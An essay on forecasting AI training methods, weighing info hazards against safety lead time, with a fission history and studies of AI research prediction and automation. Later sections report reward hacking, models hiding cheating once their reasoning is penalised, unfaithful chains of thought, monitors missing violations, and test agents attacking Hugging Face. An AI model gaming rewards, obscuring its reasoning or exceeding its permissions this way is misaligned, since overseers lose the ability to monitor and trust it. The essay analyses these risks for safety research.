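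It is hard to say how much time o1 saved its rivals. Both Chinese companies may have begun well before September 2024, since rumours about a reasoning project at OpenAI had circulated since November 2023 and DeepSeek published GRPO several months before o1 came out. DeepSeek may also have used OpenAI's models directly. *DeepSeek used OpenAI’s model to train its competitor using ‘distillation’* (Nolan, 2025) reports that accusation from David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, and Shibu reports a similar one from OpenAI. If Sacks and OpenAI are right, DeepSeek learned from a finished product, which no forecast could have provided.

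### Correct forecasts among the wrong ones

Without a demonstration, developers have to decide which forecasts to believe. Byrnes says there are dozens of theories about how the cortex works, and they all disagree. One of them may already be largely correct, but a developer who reads them all may not be able to tell which.

Developers don't have to believe a theory before testing it if the test takes little time and computing power. Byrnes points out that researchers could turn a correct and complete theory of the cortex into a simulation that does everything the cortex does. If there were 40 theories and each took three months to test, one researcher would need ten years to test them all, but 40 researchers could finish in three months. A correct idea is therefore least likely to go unnoticed among wrong ones if people can test it on one graphics card, which is the kind of idea Byrnes worries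 about. AI systems that predict the results of experiments could make the search even faster.

*We summarized the top info hazard articles* lists "attention hazard" among the risks, and a well-known forecaster can create one by pointing to an idea that was already public. Suppose one recipe out of 40 works, so a randomly chosen recipe has a 2.5% chance. If a forecaster picks the right one a fifth of the time, readers who know this should give her choice a 20% chance, eight times higher. Her choice makes the recipe more attractive to developers, even though she has added nothing to its description. But safety researchers also need forecasters with good records, because a good record gives them reason to believe a forecast.

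### Nuclear fission, 1933 to 1939

Byrnes mentions that people could arguably have discovered nuclear chain reactions years earlier. The history is useful because the idea, the experiment and the working device came at different times.

In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard realised that neutrons might release the energy in atomic nuclei. If an element gave off two neutrons for each one it absorbed, the number of neutrons would double with each step. After 80 doublings, one neutron would have become about 1.2 × 10²⁴, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium. Szilard applied for a patent in 1934 and later assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret.

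Szilard didn't know which element would sustain a chain reaction. He had something like a family forecast, and he spent much of the next few years studying the wrong elements, including beryllium and indium. His secret would have been of limited use to anyone else because it left out uranium.

Enrico Fermi's group in Rome had been bombarding uranium with neutrons and thought it had made new, heavier elements. In 1934 the German chemist Ida Noddack suggested in a journal that the uranium nuclei might instead have broken into several large pieces. She was essentially right, but hardly anyone took the idea seriously. She did no experiment to support it, and leading physicists thought it implausible. Several laboratories already had the equipment to test it. If they had believed her, they might have discovered fission more than four years earlier, in time for governments to work on it well before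 the Second World War.

Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found the evidence in Berlin in December 1938, when they detected barium, a much lighter element, in uranium they had bombarded. They published on 6 January 1939. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained the result as nuclear fission in *Nature* on 11 February, by which time physicists in several countries had confirmed it.

Szilard saw that uranium might be the element he had been looking for. He urged other physicists not to publish measurements of the neutrons that fission released. Fermi reluctantly agreed to delay, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris did not. On 18 March the group reported that fission released neutrons, and on 22 April it put the number at about 3.5 per fission. This was too high, but any figure well above one meant that a chain reaction might be possible. On 24 April, the chemists Paul Harteck and Wilhelm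 Groth wrote to the German army about the possibility of nuclear explosives.

Szilard's idea and Noddack's suggestion had led to little in more than four years, but less than four months after Hahn and Strassmann published, scientists were writing to an army about bombs. As with o1, people acted quickly once they saw evidence. The comparison is imperfect. A physicist who knew how many neutrons each fission released could estimate whether a chain reaction was possible, but AI researchers have no comparable calculation to predict whether a training method will lead to AGI.

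Secrecy may have been more effective later, when physicists applied it to a single measurement. A reactor needs a material that slows neutrons without absorbing too many of them. In 1940 Fermi and his colleagues found that very pure graphite would work, and Szilard persuaded them not to publish. In Germany, Walther Bothe measured less suitable graphite and concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons. The German project chose heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much this error delayed the project, because cost and other problems also mattered. But the measurement was useful to anyone building a reactor, and people did not need it to work out how to respond to the danger of an atomic bomb.

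### How much work remains

The fourth premise depends heavily on when one starts counting. The first self-sustaining chain reaction in a reactor, in December 1942, came more than nine years after Szilard's idea but less than four years after the publication of fission. Similarly, o1 came out 28 months after the paper on step-by-step prompting, while DeepSeek followed o1 after only 130 days. *Reverse engineering OpenAI's o1*, an analysis from the time of o1's release, judged that scaling up the system must have taken substantial effort.

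Byrnes's estimate of 0 to 30 person-years covers only the last step to superintelligence, and he thinks most of the work comes before that. He explicitly denies that developing the new paradigm from scratch will be easy. Even if he is right about the last step, developers could still have years of work left after a forecaster correctly named the family today. The fourth premise would follow from his view only if the forecast contained most of the missing algorithm.

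Even if a training method is ten years away, a correct forecast of it could do harm by saving developers a year. But safety researchers would then have nine years to use the forecast. They need to compare how much earlier it lets them start with how much earlier it lets developers finish.

### Months gained and months lost

Suppose that, without a forecast, developers would reveal a working method in month 24 and build dangerous systems with it by month 30. Safety researchers would have six months for work specific to that method and all 30 months for general safety work, such as securing computer systems or improving tests that work on any model.

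Now suppose someone publishes a correct forecast today, in month 0, and it speeds up developers by six months. They get the method working in month 18 and build dangerous systems by month 24. Safety researchers can start work specific to the method immediately, which gives them 24 months for it instead of six, or 18 more. They lose six months of general work, which now has to finish by month 24 instead of month 30.

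More generally, let K be the month in which the method would have become known, and s the number of months by which the forecast speeds up development. Specific work gains K − s months and general work loses s. If a month of specific work is worth v months of general work, publishing helps when

v(K − s) > s.

Here that means 18v > 6, so publishing helps if a month of specific work is worth more than a third of a month of general work. The result changes quickly as s grows:

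| Speed-up, s (months) | Dangerous systems arrive | Specific work gains | General work loses | Publishing helps if v is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Month 30 | 24 months | 0 months | 0 |
| 6 | Month 24 | 18 months | 6 months | 1/3 |
| 12 | Month 18 | 12 months | 12 months | 1 |
| 20 | Month 10 | 4 months | 20 months | 5 |
| 24 | Month 6 | 0 months | 24 months | It never helps |

The top row covers forecasts that developers already agree with, ignore or can't use. The bottom row covers a forecast that is itself the invention. Developers have the method as soon as such a forecast appears, so safety researchers get no extra warning.

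This calculation overstates the benefit of publishing if the same people have to do both kinds of work. Suppose there are 100 researchers. Without the forecast, they could do 2,400 person-months of general work and then 600 of specific work. With it, they have 2,400 person-months in total. If they spend all of them on specific work, publishing helps only when 2,400v > 2,400 + 600v, which means v must be above 4/3. The threshold is four times higher than before because each month of specific work now replaces a month of general work.

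A total of person-months also leaves out how long some work takes. Byrnes argues that developing new concepts, persuading other experts and building complicated tools can take years, and that ten times as many people won't do them ten times as fast. Six months might therefore be almost useless for a difficult problem that researchers could solve in 24 months. This is a reason to publish, although Byrnes uses it to argue that people should start safety work now instead of waiting for the endgame. But it also means that losing six months does more harm to any general work that would have needed all 30.

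Apart from any effect on timing, an early forecast might persuade developers to choose a safer method while several are still open. Byrnes thinks this would be very hard once a path to AGI was widely known and nearly complete, because another approach would struggle to catch up. But publishing a forecast could also destroy a careful developer's lead by revealing its method to everyone. Byrnes thinks a deliberate slowdown would need one group to be far ahead of the others and keep its algorithms very secret, so that it could use its lead for testing.

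### Publishing, sharing privately and withholding

A forecaster has good reason to publish when developers probably know the method already, or when the forecast names a family of methods but leaves the hard parts unsolved. Publishing is also more useful if many safety researchers could start work on the forecast immediately. It is most dangerous when the idea is new, nearly complete and testable with little compute, especially if the forecaster is famous enough to make people try it. There is good reason to publish most of the forecasts discussed so far. A working description of the brain's learning algorithm would be among the most dangerous to publish if Byrnes is right about how little computation the algorithm needs.

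Sharing a forecast privately can avoid some of the speed-up. Suppose a forecaster tells ten safety researchers, and there is a 25% chance that the forecast leaks immediately and speeds up development by six months. Everyone loses an average of 0.25 × 6 = 1.5 months. The ten researchers gain 24 months for specific work if there is no leak and 18 if there is one, or 22.5 on average. This would be worthwhile if ten people could do most of the necessary work.

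Sharing a forecast privately with ten people would be a poor choice if the problem needed hundreds of people, or if the ten could not publish their results without revealing the method. Byrnes says he might not want to share an opinion in secret because he may not know the person well, and they may reasonably plan to publish what they find. He also thinks that keeping secrets can cause many problems.

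An organisation can reduce those problems by agreeing on rules beforehand. Conjecture, an AI safety company, published its internal policy on information hazards so that outsiders could hold it to the policy and other organisations could work with it more easily. It acknowledges that secrecy can hurt productivity.

Other people can't correct a forecast that is withheld completely. After testingthewaters published the HRM forecast, readers challenged it, and the writer became less confident once an outside test of the architecture gave disappointing results. If the writer had decided the forecast was too dangerous to share, it might have stayed at 75%. Byrnes admits that some of his opinions may be wrong, but nobody can tell him which ones if he doesn't share them.

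A reader of *"Endgame safety" for AGI* objects that people can't solve an engineering problem if they can't discuss it freely. Byrnes answers that the fact being kept secret will probably come out eventually, and the safety work that depends on it can wait until then. If a company discovers the fact and keeps it secret, the company's own safety team can do that work. But relying on that team would leave the problem to a small group whose employer has a financial interest in the result. The plan also requires enough time after the discovery, but Byrnes expects at most two years between the first impressive systems and superintelligence.

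Researchers can reveal information by staying silent. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that leading American and British physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He concluded that they were secretly working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet project. Similarly, if a safety researcher who normally writes openly about AI methods refuses to discuss one, developers may examine it more closely.

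A forecaster who keeps a forecast private can leave a dated, sealed copy with someone else so that people can check it later. This would add to the small record of forecasts about training methods, but it wouldn't help anyone prepare in the meantime.

Secrecy also prevents the public from assessing the risk and rules out widespread research on how to make the new systems safe. Byrnes accepts these drawbacks in *Foom & Doom 1* because he thinks that if people learn how the next paradigm works, development will speed up so much that there will be no time for safety measures. Secrecy would also make it hard for governments to justify rules against a danger that nobody is willing to describe.

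Forecasters can sometimes avoid speeding up development by publishing what a method would mean for safety and leaving out how it works. Byrnes expects future systems to keep learning after developers have tested them. He warns that a system might fail to understand something during a test and work it out later, so developers could not rely on the test to show what it will be able to do. Regulators could use that warning to require repeated tests, but developers couldn't learn from it how to build such a system.

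## AI systems that predict research results and devise training methods

People normally have to run an experiment to find out whether a new training method works. An AI system that could predict the result could forecast which methods on a long list are promising. It would also help people invent methods, because a developer could have another system propose thousands of ideas and use this one to choose which to try. Popper's limit on self-prediction wouldn't rule this out, since the system would be making rough predictions about someone else's experiments.

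Even a fairly inaccurate predictor could be very useful to a developer. Suppose that five of 100 candidate methods work, and a system judges each candidate correctly 77% of the time. It will approve about four of the five that work and about 22 of the 95 that don't. About 15% of the approved methods will work, so a safety researcher still won't know which ones to prepare for. But a developer who tests those 26 will find four of the five working methods with about a quarter of the experiments needed to test all 100.

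### Choosing the better of two ideas

The 77% in this example comes from a real test in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025). Each question describes two research ideas, such as two ways of jailbreaking a model (getting it to ignore its restrictions), and the task is to predict which does better on most of a set of benchmarks. Both ideas come from the same paper, which makes the comparison fairer. The dataset has 6,000 pairs for training and 1,585 for testing.

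OpenAI's GPT-4.1 answered 51.9% of the test questions correctly before fine-tuning and 77% afterwards. In both cases a search program supplied summaries of earlier papers. Wen and colleagues describe the first score as no better than guessing, but they asked each question twice, with the ideas in opposite orders, and counted the answer as wrong if the two replies disagreed. A model that guessed at random each time would have scored 25%. GPT-4.1 may therefore have had some skill before fine-tuning, and part of its improvement may have come from giving more consistent answers.

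Twenty-five experts also judged 45 pairs of ideas about language models, with five experts on each pair. Their majority vote was right 22 times (48.9%), and the fine-tuned system was right 29 times (64.4%). Using only the best expert on each topic, chosen after the results were known, would have given a combined score of only 60%. This is good evidence that experts find the task hard, but weaker evidence about the size of the system's lead, because with 45 pairs the margin of error on the system's score is about 14 percentage points either way.

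A language model can seem to predict a result it has already read. To prevent this, Wen and colleagues used only test pairs with an idea published after GPT-4.1's training data ended in June 2024, and they limited the search program to earlier papers. They also tested the system on 33 comparisons from unpublished projects. It got 21 right (63.6%), a score that random guessing would equal or beat about 8% of the time.

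Another shortcut would be to bet on the newer idea, since authors usually report that their own method beats older ones. The system was about as accurate when the newer idea lost. It also did well when Wen and colleagues added the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas. It is harder to rule out that the descriptions of the ideas leaked the results. A language model wrote them from papers that contained the results, and although it was told to leave the results out, its wording could still have favoured the winner. The descriptions of the unpublished projects had the same weakness.

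Later studies support the general finding. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that cheaper fine-tuned models matched or outperformed leading ones, though only on research about language. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, measured 61.5% accuracy on 18,438 pairs of machine learning solutions. Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026), in *AI Research Preference Models*, gave a research agent a predictor to help it choose experiments. With the predictor, the agent matched its earlier 24-hour results in about 15 hours.

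### Predicting how much an idea helps

Choosing the better of two ideas doesn't show whether either is worth much. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) asked five leading models to predict the score that each of 288 ideas would produce on small tasks, such as identifying dog breeds. AI systems had proposed the ideas and run each one once, for at most 15 minutes. The best predictor, Claude Opus 5.5, was right 82% of the time about whether an idea would help or do harm. Its R² was 0.49, meaning its predictions and the results shared about half their variation.

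Opus 5.5's R² of 0.49 is high enough to help choose experiments. R² is the square of the correlation between predictions and results. If both are normally distributed, an idea predicted to be z standard deviations better than average will on average turn out to be √R² × z standard deviations better. The idea that Opus 5.5 ranks highest should therefore deliver about √0.49 = 70% of the gain from the best idea on the list.

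Bansal and colleagues also conclude that all five models underestimate large changes. The predictions of Opus 5.5 rose by only 0.61 for each extra unit of real change. A forecaster who is unsure should predict less extreme results than the ones that occur, so a slope below 1 does not by itself show excessive caution. The measured slope is Cov(p, y)/Var(y), where p is the prediction and y the result. If predictions are right on average at every level, then Cov(p, y) = Var(p), and the slope equals R², which for Opus 5.5 is 0.49. The actual slope was steeper, so its predictions were slightly too extreme, and the real change was about 0.49/0.61 = 80% of the change it predicted. Even a well-calibrated predictor will usually underestimate a rare breakthrough.

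In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), from Amazon and several universities, ran a test closer to the training of real language models. They gathered the results of 2,653 experiments, many of which changed a model's architecture, objective or optimiser, and measured how well Claude Opus 5 ranked new ideas. A score of 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance. The model averaged 0.51 from general knowledge alone and 0.77 when it could also read the results of earlier experiments in the same research setting. In a separate test, results from other settings raised the average from 0.63 to 0.73.

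General knowledge could still help with prediction. Variants of the optimiser Muon had mostly helped in other settings, so a simple statistical method predicted that one of them would improve Nanochat. But Nanochat already used Muon, and the variant made its score worse by 0.036 bits per byte, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Opus 5, which had not seen any earlier results, had predicted that the score would be 0.035 worse.

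For most predictions, though, the records mattered more than the choice of model. Wang and colleagues tried 13 language models in one setting, and the weakest ranked ideas better with records (0.64) than the strongest did without them (0.62). A company that has kept the results of thousands of private experiments, including failures, could therefore forecast methods much better than an outsider using the same AI system. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their approach could give such companies an advantage.

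Their pretraining experiments used models with fewer than 200 million parameters. A predictor trained mainly on results from such small experiments could easily overlook a method whose advantage, like the transformer's, appears mostly at scale.

### From prediction to invention

Several members of the same group then used reinforcement learning to teach a model to propose better ways of training language models (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*). They estimated that testing 25,600 proposals experimentally, at 45 GPU-hours each, would cost more than $16 million. Instead, they had OpenAI's GPT-6-sol predict how much each proposal would help, rewarded the proposing model for high predictions, and ran only 200 real experiments.

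On new tasks with ordinary language models, the trained model's proposals improved the score by an average of 0.017 bits per byte, compared with 0.007 for GPT-6-sol's own proposals. The trained model also did well on a family of language models that Lin and colleagues had excluded from its training. About 39% of its proposals on the first set of tasks still made the score worse, and all the gains came from refining existing training recipes.

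Lin and colleagues also found reward hacking. When they never updated the predictor's records, its accuracy at ranking pairs of proposals fell from 72% to 37%, because the proposing model had learned to produce ideas that the predictor overrated. For example, the predictor predicted that one optimiser change would improve Nanochat, but the change made it worse. The share of Nanochat proposals containing that change rose from 30% to 79%. In the main experiment, they regularly tested highly rated proposals and gave the predictor the results, and the share fell to 8%.

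If developers use a predictor to choose their experiments, they will try an unusual number of ideas that it overrates. A safety researcher who uses a similar predictor to forecast which of those ideas will succeed could then get overconfident answers.

Other researchers have automated the invention of reinforcement learning algorithms without using a language model to propose ideas. Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, searched for a complete update rule, which determines what an agent should predict and how it should learn from its predictions. Such a search has two levels. At the lower level, an agent with parameters θ practises a task and changes them by a rule with parameters η:

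θₖ₊₁ = U(θₖ, experience; η).

At the upper level, the search adjusts η so that agents trained by the rule earn more reward. Human-designed algorithms often rely on a value function, an estimate of how much reward will follow from a situation, but the search found an alternative. Although Oh and colleagues used only toy tasks in the search, the rule also worked to some extent on Atari video games.

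A successor called DiscoRL, published in *Nature* in 2025, was much more successful. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) describes how DiscoRL's released rule, Disco103, matched or beat human-designed algorithms on Atari and two other game benchmarks, Procgen and Crafter. The search for that rule used Atari and Procgen games, so Crafter is better evidence that the rule carries over to new tasks. Success on these benchmarks doesn't guarantee success when several agents learn together, because each agent's partners also keep changing.

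*GREMLIN* (2026), a smaller search based on DiscoRL, gives an idea of how much computation such searches need. An earlier version of the DiscoRL rule took about 600 million steps of play in each of 57 Atari games, or 34.2 billion in total. This was possible because simulating old video games takes little computation. A similar search over ways to pretrain a large language model would need many computationally intensive training runs, so a predictor that used little computation would be very valuable.

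People still designed DiscoRL's search, including the form of the update rule and the games used to discover it. Of the three levels of forecast, they supplied the recipe, and the search filled in much of the specification. Someone could therefore correctly forecast that developers will search for update rules automatically and still know little about the resulting rule. The rule is a neural network's weights, so even its discoverers would have to study it to work out what it does.

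### How much AI research is automated

The leading companies publish their own estimates. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's AI agents were running for a total of 3.1 workdays for every human workday. This figure measures effort, some of which may have achieved nothing.

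OpenAI also reports that people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning. People still decided which ideas and results to pursue, and those decisions determine the company's next training method.

Anthropic rates the automation of each research task from level 0 (no AI involvement) to level 5 (AI working entirely on its own). At level 4, AI "leads" by doing most of the work from general instructions while people supervise. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology site, Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. None of the work had reached level 5. Anthropic drew up its list of about 15,000 tasks from internal records. The growth may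 well be real, but Anthropic relied on Claude itself to judge how far each task was automated.

An investigation by METR, an independent research organisation, gives some support to the companies' claims. METR studied Anthropic for 11 weeks and reported in November 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's main estimate that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

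Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive. They may have overestimated, and even if they were right, the company as a whole may have gained less. If AI made half of the work 12 times as fast and left the other half unchanged, the whole would go 1/(0.5 + 0.5/12) ≈ 1.8 times as fast. Speeding up the first half further could not raise the total beyond a factor of two. However, METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks to further progress, so the second half may be speeding up too.

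The best evidence for caution comes from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026), which tested agents on the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. They did all the engineering without human help, but the researchers who wrote the two papers judged that the agents had made no substantial progress on either question. Two papers are a very small sample, and companies have released better models since July.

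Agents may be improving at the choices those projects required. According to a summary on gentic.news, Anthropic found that its best model picked a better next step than the human researcher 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. But picking the next step in a project a person has planned is easier than planning one. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

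### Lead time and better forecasts

Lead time is the time between learning which training method will matter and the arrival of dangerous systems built with it. Faster research could shorten this lead time and bring the next method sooner. Scott Alexander estimates a nine-year median wait for an advance as big as the transformer, assuming that past research is a guide to future research. If researchers now did 1.9 years' worth of work in a year, the median wait would fall to 9/1.9 ≈ 4.7 years.

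METR's figure doesn't justify such a precise correction, because benchmark scores can rise faster without new methods arriving any sooner. So far, the experiments give much clearer evidence that AI systems can choose and refine changes to existing recipes than that they can find new families of methods. Faster changes to recipes in the next few years therefore seem more likely than a new paradigm arriving on a predictable schedule. These changes could still cause trouble for safety researchers, because details such as DeepSeek's reward for keeping to one language can determine whether a safety measure works.

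Safety researchers could use the same predictors to choose which methods to study. They could also predict safety effects, such as whether a proposed change would make a model's chain of thought harder to read, which would be more useful than predicting which method will perform best. Wen and colleagues included some work on jailbreaks and alignment, but most of the experiments measured only performance. To train a predictor for safety, researchers would need records of the effects of many different training changes on both performance and safety. They could start collecting these records now on small open models, although the results might not hold for large ones.

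*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) points out that existing data may not show whether automation speeds up work on capabilities more than work on safety. Companies have a head start on capabilities because they already have the records, the computing power and clear scores to improve. They may also keep what they learn secret. Anthropic removed the details of what was driving its acceleration from METR's public report, and McCandlish explained that they were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" to go faster. That concern is reasonable, but withholding the details leaves outside safety researchers without some of the best evidence about how future systems will be trained.

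None of these studies tested whether an AI system can predict which methods leading developers will adopt a year later. Adoption depends on costs, competition and how well a method works at full scale, as well as on the result of one experiment. Researchers could test this by giving several models the same list of candidate methods, recording the probability of adoption each model assigns to each method, and checking a year later which ones were adopted. The list should include plenty of methods that look promising but will probably fail, like the HRM, so that a model can't score well just by assigning high probabilities to whatever is exciting at the time.

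## Which safety measures depend on the training method

Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) limit the safety plan in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* to large pretrained models that learn by gradient descent, which changes the weights in small steps that reduce the model's errors. They think powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030, so they favour measures that developers could quickly add to their current training procedures. They also assume approximate continuity, meaning that capabilities won't jump while computation and research effort grow gradually. This would let them test a measure on one system and correct it before the next.

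Gradient descent is a broad condition, since developers used it to train LSTMs and now use it for transformers and HRM-Text. The continuity assumption is riskier, because it would fail for Byrnes's brain-like algorithm if he is right about how suddenly such systems would become dangerous.

Many safety measures also depend on narrower features of training, which people may not notice until developers change them. Past changes are the best evidence of which measures keep working when training methods change. RLHF, for example, has already kept working through one large change.

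### RLHF

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues used RLHF to train neural networks to play Atari games and control simulated robots. People compared pairs of one- to two-second video clips of an agent's behaviour instead of pairs of written answers. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour to make.

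The reward model applied Bradley and Terry's formula to the sum of the predicted rewards over each clip. To apply the method to language models, researchers replaced the clips with pieces of text and kept the formula. OpenAI did this with GPT-2 in 2019 and with InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in 2022. People preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to answers from GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

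Language models did need one important addition. The robots started with no skills, but a pretrained model already writes well, and careless reinforcement can ruin that. OpenAI therefore trained the model to maximise

r(y) − β log[π(y)/π₀(y)],

where r(y) is the reward model's score for answer y, π(y) is the probability that the model now gives that answer, π₀(y) is the probability it gave before this stage, and β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting away.

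RLHF transferred well because it assumes little about the system. It requires that people can tell good behaviour from bad when they see it, and that training can use a score. Both conditions can hold whether the system is performing a jump or writing a paragraph.

Its main weakness, that models can learn to get good ratings without doing the task well, also transferred. In the 2017 work, a simulated robot meant to grasp an object learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it. In 2019, models trained to summarise articles learned to copy whole sentences, perhaps because the people rating them relied on simple rules of thumb.

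This weakness gets worse as systems become more capable, whatever the training method. Shah and colleagues expect supervision to become harder as AI systems surpass their overseers, so they plan to use AI to help with it. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes that AI systems already do most of the evaluation when developers reward models for following written principles. He finds this very effective in the average case but brittle in situations that training didn't cover. When OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026, they followed a rule against manipulating people but took other actions that went against the spirit of their training.

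Companies have trained widely used products with the technique for years, which is strong evidence that it transferred. There is much less evidence that it makes models behave well in unfamiliar situations.

### Reward hacking

An understanding of a problem can also outlast the systems in which researchers first found it. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues described reward hacking in reinforcement learning agents. For example, if developers reward a cleaning robot for seeing no mess, it might disable its vision. Later that year, OpenAI trained an agent to score points in a boat-racing game called CoastRunners. The boat circled, hitting the same targets repeatedly, and never finished the race, but it scored about 20% more than human players on average.

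The problem can arise whenever training rewards a score that differs from what developers want. It was first described for robots and games. It was less pressing for language models that only predicted text, because developers did not reward them for completing tasks, but it became important when developers added reinforcement learning.

By 2025, OpenAI researchers were finding that their own reasoning models exploited flaws in the scoring of coding tasks (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*). In 2026, a model that Lin and colleagues trained to propose better training recipes learned to exploit the system that predicted the recipes' results.

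The attack on Hugging Face may be a related case. It happened while OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills, and METR concluded in August that the main motive seemed to be finding out how the test's scorer worked. Because the attack happened during a test and not a training run, it is only indirect evidence of what training had rewarded.

The proposed fixes for reward hacking have carried over to language models less completely than the description of the problem. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* suggested combining several rewards, and planting deliberate flaws as tripwires to reveal when an agent exploits one. Both ideas make sense for language models, but somebody still has to find the unintended flaws in each new scoring program. A researcher who studied the problem in 2016 would have known what kind of flaw to look for in 2025, but not which parts of a scoring program would have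 it.

### Why people can read a model's reasoning

Chain-of-thought monitoring became possible because training methods changed. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak recalls that about ten years ago researchers expected to build agents from neural networks that reasoned in high-dimensional vector spaces. People could have supervised those agents' actions but not their plans. He says it was lucky that developers built reasoning models out of language models instead.

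A transformer processes each token through its layers in order, and information can't move from a later layer back to an earlier one. To do further work on a result from a late layer, the model has to write a token and read it back in. Korbak and colleagues infer that any long enough series of steps must pass through the text. Suppose a problem needs 1,000 steps, each depending on the one before, and each of a model's 100 layers can do one step. The model then needs at least ten passes through its layers, so it must write at least nine tokens along the way.

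Models also write out reasoning when they don't need to. This is helpful, but it gives less assurance than a task so hard that the model has to write out its reasoning, because a model could lose the habit and still do easy tasks. In either case, its words need to keep their ordinary meanings. Korbak and colleagues think they generally do, because pretraining teaches a model to use language much as people do.

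There is good evidence that reading a model's chain of thought helps with oversight. Baker and colleagues found that GPT-4o could detect reward hacking by a stronger reasoning model by reading that model's chain of thought. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring chains of thought can be far more effective than monitoring actions and final outputs alone. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that reading the agents' chains of thought was one of the only ways investigators could work out what happened in the Hugging Face attack (Kahn, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future*, 2026).

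But readable reasoning can leave out what determined the answer. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic researchers gave models hints about the answers to test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Other researchers argue that a hint can shape the written steps without the model mentioning it, so these figures may exaggerate the problem.

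Exame also reports a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute in which a monitor caught fewer violations when it could read the other model's reasoning. GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records of violations by GPT-6 Astra and missed 19% of them when it saw only the actions, but 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought. OpenAI's system card doesn't explain the difference or give the number of records. The two models belong to the same family, so they may share blind spots, and a monitor from another company might do better.

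### Rewards that reach the reasoning text

Developers can also lose readable reasoning without changing the architecture. Korbak and colleagues warn that reasoning may drift away from plain English as developers use more reinforcement learning, because a reward for correct answers does not favor readable reasoning. This happened to a mild degree in R1-Zero, which mixed languages in its reasoning.

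Rewarding a model's reasoning directly is another threat. A developer might reward a model for reasoning briefly, in a certain style or without offensive content. The model could then learn to write reasoning that scores well but no longer reflects how it reaches its answers. Baker and colleagues tested this by penalising a model when a monitor found signs of cheating in its reasoning. With too much of this training, the model kept cheating, but the signs became much harder to find.

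Even rewards on the final answer can affect the reasoning, because the same weights produce both. If people see the reasoning when they rate answers, their opinion of it can also influence the reward model.

DeepSeek's reward for keeping reasoning text in one language shows how hard it is to tell whether a reward on that text helps or harms monitoring. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes separate measures of whether a reader can follow the text (legibility) and whether the text contains the reasoning that leads to the answer (coverage). DeepSeek's reward improved legibility, but that doesn't tell us whether it helped or harmed coverage.

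OpenAI has tried to avoid rewarding the reasoning text at all. Pachocki says this was the main reason for hiding o1-preview's chain of thought from users, and that stopping rivals from copying it was secondary. If customers had been able to read the reasoning, OpenAI would have been under pressure to make it presentable.

The rule is getting harder to follow as models do more complicated work. Pachocki explains that models' reasoning now blends with tool use and with messages to people and other AI systems. Developers have to supervise many of those interactions, so some of that training can affect the reasoning too.

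Korbak and colleagues think a developer might reasonably reward good reasoning in the chain of thought if doing so made a model much better behaved and only slightly harder to monitor. This trade-off is hard to judge in advance because researchers still don't know how much of this training a model can undergo before its chain of thought can no longer be monitored reliably.

### Whether GPT-6 Astra uses latent reasoning

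The authors of *AI 2027* put the arrival of latent reasoning in March 2027. At the start of September 2026, the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI had built part of GPT-6 Astra as a looped transformer, which sends information through some of its layers several times before it writes a token. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, said that if this was true it "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date", according to Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*

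Kahn says that Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers replied that the company had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. So Astra apparently does some extra computation in its internal states, but it still writes out a chain of thought, which OpenAI monitors. No leading model is publicly known to have replaced written reasoning with latent reasoning. Researchers have built smaller looped models, such as Huginn, which has 3.5 billion parameters.

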